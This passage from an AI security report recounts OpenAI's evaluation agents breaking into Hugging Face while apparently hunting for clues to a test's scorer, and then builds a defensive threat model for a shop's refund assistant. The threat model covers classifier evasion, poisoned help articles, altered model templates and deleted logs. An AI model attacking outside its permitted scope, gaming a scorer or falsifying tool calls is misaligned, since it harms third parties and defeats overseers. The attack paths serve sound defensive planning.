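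| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models | Both companies continued investigating |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported on 24 July, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI had noticed only after Hugging Face contained the threat. OpenAI said the article had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, and OpenAI's own dates support the article's central claim.

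Hugging Face's records showed what the attacker did but not who it was. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted its security alerts, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Analysis agents then examined over 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes the company's later account, puts the total at about 17,600 recovered actions. These begin on 9 July, two days before the break-in, because investigators recovered the attacking agents' logs from a code sandbox.

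In the agents' files, OpenAI's staff found two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Neither company could have made this match with its own records alone, which is a good argument for sharing such details soon after an attack.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' messages and reasoning revealed a motive that ordinary network records could not have shown. They seemed to want clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than the answers themselves.

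OpenAI had received alerts before the attack, so better detectors alone might not have prevented it. The staff who responded on 27 June found the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The test probably made them easier to dismiss, because staff expect hacking agents to scan and attack things. A company that tests its own security needs to define the permitted targets in advance, so that staff can recognise an attack on anything else.

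Some earlier activity seems to have produced no useful alert. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that the agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the site from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that this probing led to a breach. Detecting the probing might have prevented the July attack, as Wiedermann-Moeller argues, but only if OpenAI had responded more firmly than it did to the June alert.

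### What the three organisations recommend

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If on-call teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when staff let the test continue. OpenAI is also adding decoys, sensors on individual machines, regular tests of its controls and tools for shutting down evaluations quickly.

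OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it assessed this, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. The rate matters because a rule to pause after any alert that isn't clearly false could stop a lot of legitimate work. The insurer could apply the rule only to large payments and settings changes, while continuing to answer ordinary questions.

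After an attack spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It also advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. When its staff first gave the attack records to commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open model, GLM-5.2, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that companies should monitor the accounts and credentials that programs use, because the agents relied heavily on these once they could run code.

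METR's investigation did not cover safeguards or remedies, but in a separate proposal reported by The Decoder, METR asks AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Using AI to read these records has limits. In METR's own work, an automated search found false tool calls in 96 transcripts but missed several others, including some by the agent that had started the main message board. The analysis agents also made other mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. Investigators should therefore test such a search on transcripts they have already read themselves, and check some of those it marks as harmless.

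## Choosing mitigations, with a worked threat model

Adopting every control against defence evasion would take more money and staff than a company has, and some of those controls would do nothing for its system. Engineers therefore have to choose, and this section uses a fictional example to show how.

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as an assistant to answer customers' messages. The shop downloaded the model from a public registry and runs it on its own servers. The assistant looks up answers in a document store of help articles and has a refund tool. A fraud classifier, a detection model trained on past refunds, scores each refund request and holds suspicious ones for a supervisor. Any refund above £50 also needs a supervisor's approval, but that rule is only a setting in the assistant.

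An attacker has bought a support employee's password and session cookie. The employee's account can edit help articles, change the assistant's settings and read a shared folder where the data scientists left a copy of the fraud classifier. The attacker wants to collect refunds for unreturned goods for as long as possible.

### A test for including a mitigation

A mitigation belongs in the threat model if it breaks a named attack path, detects the attack in time for defenders to act, or reduces the damage. Someone must also own it and test it.

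Having to name the path each control breaks rules out some controls that sound sensible. MITRE recommends encrypting AI models (AML.M0012), which would protect the classifier if someone stole the disk. But encryption breaks none of this attacker's paths, because the shop's file store decrypts the classifier for any account with permission to read it, including the stolen account. Removing the support team's access to the folder does break one. The shop may still want encryption for other reasons, but it shouldn't lower its estimate of this risk because of it.

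An alert can prevent damage only if someone acts on it before the damage becomes final. If the shop sends each day's refunds to its bank at 6 p.m., a supervisor who reads an alert at 5 p.m. can cancel a false refund, but one who reads it the next morning can only investigate. The shop should therefore measure the time until somebody makes a decision, which may be much longer than the time until the alert.

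The owner of each mitigation should be a named person. MITRE sorts mitigations into policy, technical measures for AI and technical measures for ordinary computer security, which gives a first idea of which team is responsible. But it puts access control on stored models (AML.M0005) under policy, and the shared folder will stay open until an administrator changes its permissions.

### Controls that work when detection fails

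For high-impact actions, the engineer should first choose controls that still work if every detector misses the attack. The shop can calculate the effect of a spending limit in advance, but it can't know how often its classifier will miss requests from an attacker who has a copy of the classifier.

Suppose the shop makes 200 refunds a day averaging £25, or £5,000 in total. It sets its payment system to hold further refunds for a supervisor's approval once the day's total reaches £7,500. On an average day, the attacker can then take at most £2,500 without approval. If warehouse staff compare refunds with returned goods once a week, the loss could reach £17,500 before they notice. A daily comparison would cut that to about £2,500. Neither figure depends on how well the classifier works. Honest customers will wait longer for their money on busy days.

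A case in ATLAS shows the danger of relying on detection. From October 2020 to December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. According to MITRE, he wore the same wigs in the photographs on forged driving licences and in the selfies he sent to ID.me, a company that verifies identities. ID.me's system matched the faces correctly, since both pictures were of him. A more accurate face-matching model would not have helped, but contacting the people whose identities he used, at addresses from older records, might have.

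Detection alone is enough where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours, the shop can correct them, and a supervisor who had to approve every such answer would have no time for refunds.

### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Companies often add several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the shop has three filters that check help articles for malicious instructions, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.1% of attacks. But suppose 4% of attacks share a trait that all three filters miss, such as being worded like an ordinary refund policy. Together, the filters would then miss at least 4% of attacks, which is at least 40 times as many.

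The other attacks add very little. Each filter's 10% includes the 4% with the shared trait, so it misses another 6% of all attacks. That is 6 out of the remaining 96, or 6.25%. If the filters miss these independently, the joint miss rate is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³ ≈ 0.0402

A fourth filter with the same weakness would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 4.00%, stopping two more attacks in every 10,000. A weaker control of another kind would stop far more attacks. If the refund tool checked each request against the shop's order records, and this check stopped half of all attacks regardless of wording, it would reduce the joint miss rate to 2%, stopping about 200 more attacks in every 10,000.

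These figures describe a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker who discovers the shared trait will use it every time, and the three filters may then stop none of the attacks. Filters are most likely to share a weakness if they were trained on similar data or read the same text. They can also fail together if one account controls them all. If the stolen account can turn off all three, the shop should count them as one layer against this attacker.

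To measure the overlap, testers should run the same attacks through every filter and count those that all of them miss. They also need a large sample. If none of 300 attacks gets past all three filters, the true joint miss rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a joint miss, and the claim would still apply only to attacks like those in the test.

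### Finding candidates in ATLAS

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 37 mitigations, and an engineer can look up a technique to get a list of candidates.

Looking up only the evasion techniques would miss the controls the shop needs most. MITRE links no mitigation to eight of the fifteen techniques under Defence Evasion, including Impersonation, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull and Manipulate User LLM Chat History. For Modify AI Agent Configuration, the only linked mitigation is AI Red Team (AML.M0035), which means testing whether someone can change the settings and then improving the controls that failed. But MITRE links twelve mitigations to AML.T0053, which covers an attacker's use of an agent's tools. They include human approval, narrow permissions and checks on what the agent passes to a tool. To find these, the engineer has to look up every step of the path, including the refund at the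 end.

A mitigation may help against a technique even if ATLAS doesn't link the two. MITRE's description of Vulnerability Scanning (AML.M0016) recommends scanners that can handle corrupt model files, but ATLAS doesn't link this mitigation to Corrupt AI Model. Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) covers stored chat history but isn't linked to the technique for editing it. Having many linked mitigations also doesn't guarantee a strong defence. Adaptive attackers can get round several of the seven linked to Evade AI Model.

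Six mitigations have "Predictive AI" in their names, which limits MITRE's advice to models that return a label, score or other prediction.

| Mitigation | Use for the shop's fraud classifier |
|---|---|
| Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) | Hide the fraud score from customers and support staff |
| Predictive AI Model Hardening (AML.M0003) | Train on disguised fraud as well as past cases |
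| Predictive AI Ensembles (AML.M0006) | Add a model that uses different information, such as delivery records |
| Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion (AML.M0009) | None, because refund requests involve no cameras or other sensors |
| Predictive AI Input Restoration (AML.M0010) | Little, because altering amounts or dates could remove evidence of fraud |
| Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015) | Look for repeated small changes to similar requests |

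MITRE doesn't recommend any of the six for systems that write text, such as the assistant. For those, it has three mitigations with "Generative AI" in their names: guardrails, guidelines and model alignment. The labels describe only the scope of MITRE's advice, so an ensemble of language models could still be useful, but the shop would need its own evidence before relying on one.

### SAFE-AI and NIST's controls

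Companies may also have to explain their choices to auditors, who often use a different catalogue. NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53 lists security controls for all kinds of information systems. US federal agencies generally choose controls from it using NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links AI threats, many of them from ATLAS, to SP 800-53 controls. Kressel and colleagues wrote it for MITRE because NIST had not yet revised its control catalogue for AI. The framework divides a system into the environment, the AI platform, the AI model and the AI data. For each threat, it lists the controls that apply to each element, because the same control may need different guidance for a server and for a training dataset.

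The shop's document store is hard to place in this scheme. Kressel and colleagues define AI data as data for training and tuning, but the assistant is not trained on the help articles it reads. A team might put the store in the environment, because storage belongs there, and protect it against theft and deletion. The team could then overlook the risk that someone with permission to edit an article can influence the assistant.

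SAFE-AI adds advice to three of the seven steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. During preparation, for example, an organisation should identify AI specialists and reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate. Kressel and colleagues provide interview questions and answers for the assessment, because assessors used to ordinary systems may overlook threats specific to AI.

These questions are useful because SP 800-53 controls are general, so a company can meet the wording of one without stopping the attack. The examples below, which are not from SAFE-AI, apply five of the controls to the shop.

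| SP 800-53 control | What would help the shop | What might pass a careless assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Removing support staff's access to the classifier's files | Creating a support role but leaving the shared folder open |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Checking every refund against the order | Rejecting messages that are too long |
| SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Refusing a model or template with an unapproved checksum | Checking the weights but not the template |
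| AU-9, Protection of Audit Information | Keeping logs where the assistant's administrators can't alter them | Restricting the logs to a group that includes the stolen account |
| CA-8, Penetration Testing | Testing what an attacker can do with a support account | Testing only the public website |

SAFE-AI predates MITRE's mitigations for agents' permissions and human approval, so a team that uses it for an agent has to add those itself.

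NIST has since begun work on AI overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 by selecting and adjusting controls for a particular use. In a concept paper of August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. The shop would probably need those for predictive AI and single agents, and perhaps the one for generative AI. The concept paper was only a plan, so a company should check which overlays NIST has published before promising an auditor that it will follow them. NIST was still gathering views on agents in 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper in response to one of its requests for information.

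### Four attack paths

The table gives one path for each of the four groups of evasion techniques: those that deceive a detection model, a language-model filter, a supply-chain check, and a user or investigator. All four paths start from the stolen account.

| | Detection model | Language-model filter | Supply-chain check | User or investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack path** | Copy the classifier, practise offline, then request false refunds from customer accounts | Edit a help article so that the assistant grants refunds without an order | Write to an engineer as a colleague and recommend a "faster" copy of the model with an altered template | Turn off approval for large refunds, then delete the conversations |
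| **ATLAS techniques** | AML.T0015 | AML.T0068 | AML.T0073, AML.T0018.003 | AML.T0081, AML.T0092 |
| **Detection point** | Fraud classifier | Filter on retrieved articles | Registry's file scan | Supervisor's weekly reading of conversations |
| **How it could miss** | The attacker knows which requests get low scores | The instruction reads like ordinary policy | The template is plain text with no malware | The conversations are gone |
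| **Chosen mitigation** | Daily refund limit, and no access to the classifier for support staff | Refund tool checks the order, amount and original card in the sales system | Server loads only files whose checksums an engineer has approved after comparing the template with the original | Payment system requires the approval, and a separate account keeps the logs |
| **Rejected mitigation and reason** | Query limits, because the attacker practises offline | A firmer system prompt, because the model may still follow the article | Accepting any valid signature, because the attacker can sign the file | An alert from the assistant, because the stolen account can turn it off |
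| **Residual risk** | False refunds within the daily limit | Wrong advice to customers, and refunds on real orders without a return | A backdoor in the original model | Small refunds, or a deceived supervisor |
| **Test** | Give testers the classifier and measure how much money they can take | Plant a false policy in a test copy and request a refund | Propose a harmless altered template as an update | Turn off approval, request a £500 refund and look for both events in the separate log |

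The fraud-classifier path resembles a red-team exercise that Microsoft ran against one of its own Azure services. According to MITRE, the team entered through a valid account, found the target model and its training data, and copied both. The team then prepared adversarial examples offline, checked them on the live service, and carried out the attack.

Removing access to the classifier takes little effort but may not be enough. MITRE also describes an exercise in which Kaspersky researchers evaded one of the company's malware detectors without a copy of the model. They took apart the program that prepared files for the detector, learned which features it used and trained a stand-in model. Most of the malware they altered then evaded detection. An attacker might similarly learn the shop's fraud signals from a staff manual, so the daily limit remains the more important control.

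On the document-store path, the shop could also require a second person to approve edits to help articles. That would delay routine corrections, so it makes sense only for articles about refunds and payments. On the supply-chain path, the message comes from a colleague's real account, so checking the sender's name won't help. The engineer has to judge the file without relying on who recommended it.

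The shop must also make sure that the stolen account has no administrative rights in the payment system, or the attacker could turn off the approval requirement for large refunds.

The chosen controls depend heavily on the payment and sales systems, so a flaw in either would weaken several defences at once. The most likely weakness is an exception to the normal process. If support staff can send a refund to a bank account when a customer's card has expired, the attacker can try to use that exception for every false refund. The shop should require a supervisor to telephone the customer before approving a refund of this kind.

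Someone senior then has to decide what to do about the remaining risk. The options Kressel and colleagues list are to accept it, transfer it, ignore it, or manage it in other ways, such as insurance and contingency planning. The shop might accept an occasional loss of £2,500 but insure against a larger one. Ignoring the risk costs nothing at first, but then nobody has a reason to notice when it grows.

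### Testing the paths

MITRE added AI Red Team to ATLAS on 21 July 2026. It divides a red-team exercise into planning, execution and assessment. During planning, the shop would agree which accounts and systems the testers may attack, when they must stop and whom to call. The testers would use a separate payment system that can't send real money.

MITRE recommends measuring both the effect on the AI and the effect on the whole system. For the shop, these are the share of false refund requests that the classifier misses and the amount of money the testers obtain. The two can differ greatly. If the classifier misses 80% of the requests but the order check stops them all, the classifier needs improvement but the shop has lost nothing. Even with a low miss rate, the shop could lose £10,000 if one large refund got through.

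After the exercise, the testers have to remove their accounts, altered data and any instructions they planted. A false policy left in the document store could mislead the assistant for months. MITRE also advises recording attacks that failed, giving each finding an owner, and retesting the corrected system.

The shop can turn each successful attack into a script that repeats the same steps, which is called attack emulation. For example, a script could turn off approval in a test copy of the assistant, request a £500 refund and check that the payment system holds it. The May 2026 expansion of ATLAS that Cunningham and Dotter describe also included new emulation capabilities. Scripts take little enough effort to run after every update, but an attacker who changes one step may succeed where the script fails, so the shop still needs people to look for new routes.

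### What exercises find and miss

Red-team exercises are good at finding attacks that span two teams' work. In Microsoft's Azure exercise, a test of the model alone would not have shown how easily the attackers could copy it. An ordinary penetration test might have stopped once the testers had the model, without trying to fool the service.

Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, an automated tool that writes new test prompts and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets did. They also summarise a study of red-teaming 100 generative AI products, which found that automation increased coverage but people were still essential. This evidence is mostly about unsafe answers from language models, so it may not apply to an attack that combines a stolen account, a settings change and a refund.

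There is much less evidence on what exercises miss. MITRE's case studies mostly describe attacks that worked and don't report how many weaknesses each team overlooked, so nobody can use them to calculate the chance that a system is safe after an exercise that finds no weaknesses.

A test planned entirely from a catalogue also misses any threats the catalogue lacks. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS lacked, including stealing commercial language models through queries and extracting data that a model has memorised. The July 2026 release of ATLAS has techniques for model extraction and data leakage, so the gap is now smaller than they suggest. They used a ChatGPT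 model to extract the threats, which may have introduced mistakes.

One of their examples is still worth adding to a test plan. An attacker asks the model to compare options, then uses its preferences to improve each attempt. The attack needs only text queries, so hiding confidence scores may not prevent it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems and found five threats that no framework covered. The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a software security non-profit, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. They also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is consistent with the 65.3% only if that figure includes partial coverage. Because generative AI produced the original list of threats, the study is more useful for finding ideas to test than for ranking frameworks.

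Non-determinism had the lowest average score of any category. Behaviour varies between runs, so a single successful test is weak evidence. If the assistant grants a false refund in 5% of runs, testers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The order check is easier to test because it is ordinary software and should give the same result every time.

Exercises can also give a false impression of how staff will respond. Supervisors who expect a test may read alerts more carefully than usual. They may mistake a real attack for part of the exercise, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face intrusion. One person should keep a list of the testers' accounts and working times, so that supervisors can quickly check whether an alert came from the test.

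### When to revise the threat model

Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red-team exercises, especially after a change to an application's structure. For the shop, that means reviewing the threat model whenever a model, tool, data source or permission changes, because a small change can reopen a path the shop had closed.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
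| **Model:** the shop trains the assistant on customers' conversations | The assistant reveals private details or becomes easier to manipulate | Requests for invented customer records that testers put in the training data |
| **Tool:** the assistant can change delivery addresses | An attacker redirects a parcel, then claims a refund because it never arrived | Attacks that use both tools |
| **Data source:** product reviews enter the document store | Any customer can write text that the assistant will read | A false refund policy inside a review |
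| **Permission:** support staff can refund to a bank account | The stolen account avoids the rule about the original card | False refunds that use the exception |

Adding product reviews to the document store is the most serious change in the table. An attacker would no longer need a stolen account to reach the store, and requiring a second person to approve help articles wouldn't cover reviews. The refund tool's order check would still work, because it doesn't depend on where the false policy came from.

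If the shop trained the model on customers' conversations, it would have to restrict who can copy the new version, even if anyone could download the original for free. Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive if it has changed after exposure to sensitive information, because someone may be able to extract that information by asking the right questions.

Adding a tool can change how an agent uses the tools it already has. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests in which agents overloaded with tools, in some cases more than 20, chose the wrong one up to half the time. The error rate varies by model and set of tools, but the refund tests are worth repeating even after adding a tool unrelated to refunds.

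News from outside, such as a new ATLAS release or a report from AI Incident Sharing, should also prompt a review. AI Incident Sharing is a scheme from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) in which trusted contributors exchange protected, anonymised reports of real incidents, much as airlines share safety data (CTID, 2024). A report that attackers are buying support employees' cookies would be a good reason for the shop to cancel old sessions and test all four paths again. Anonymous reports may omit details that an engineer needs, such as which product failed.

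The shop should also schedule regular reviews, perhaps every three months, in case nobody reports a change. At each review, the engineer can compare the live system's permissions with those in the threat model and remove any that an administrator granted for an urgent job and forgot to cancel.
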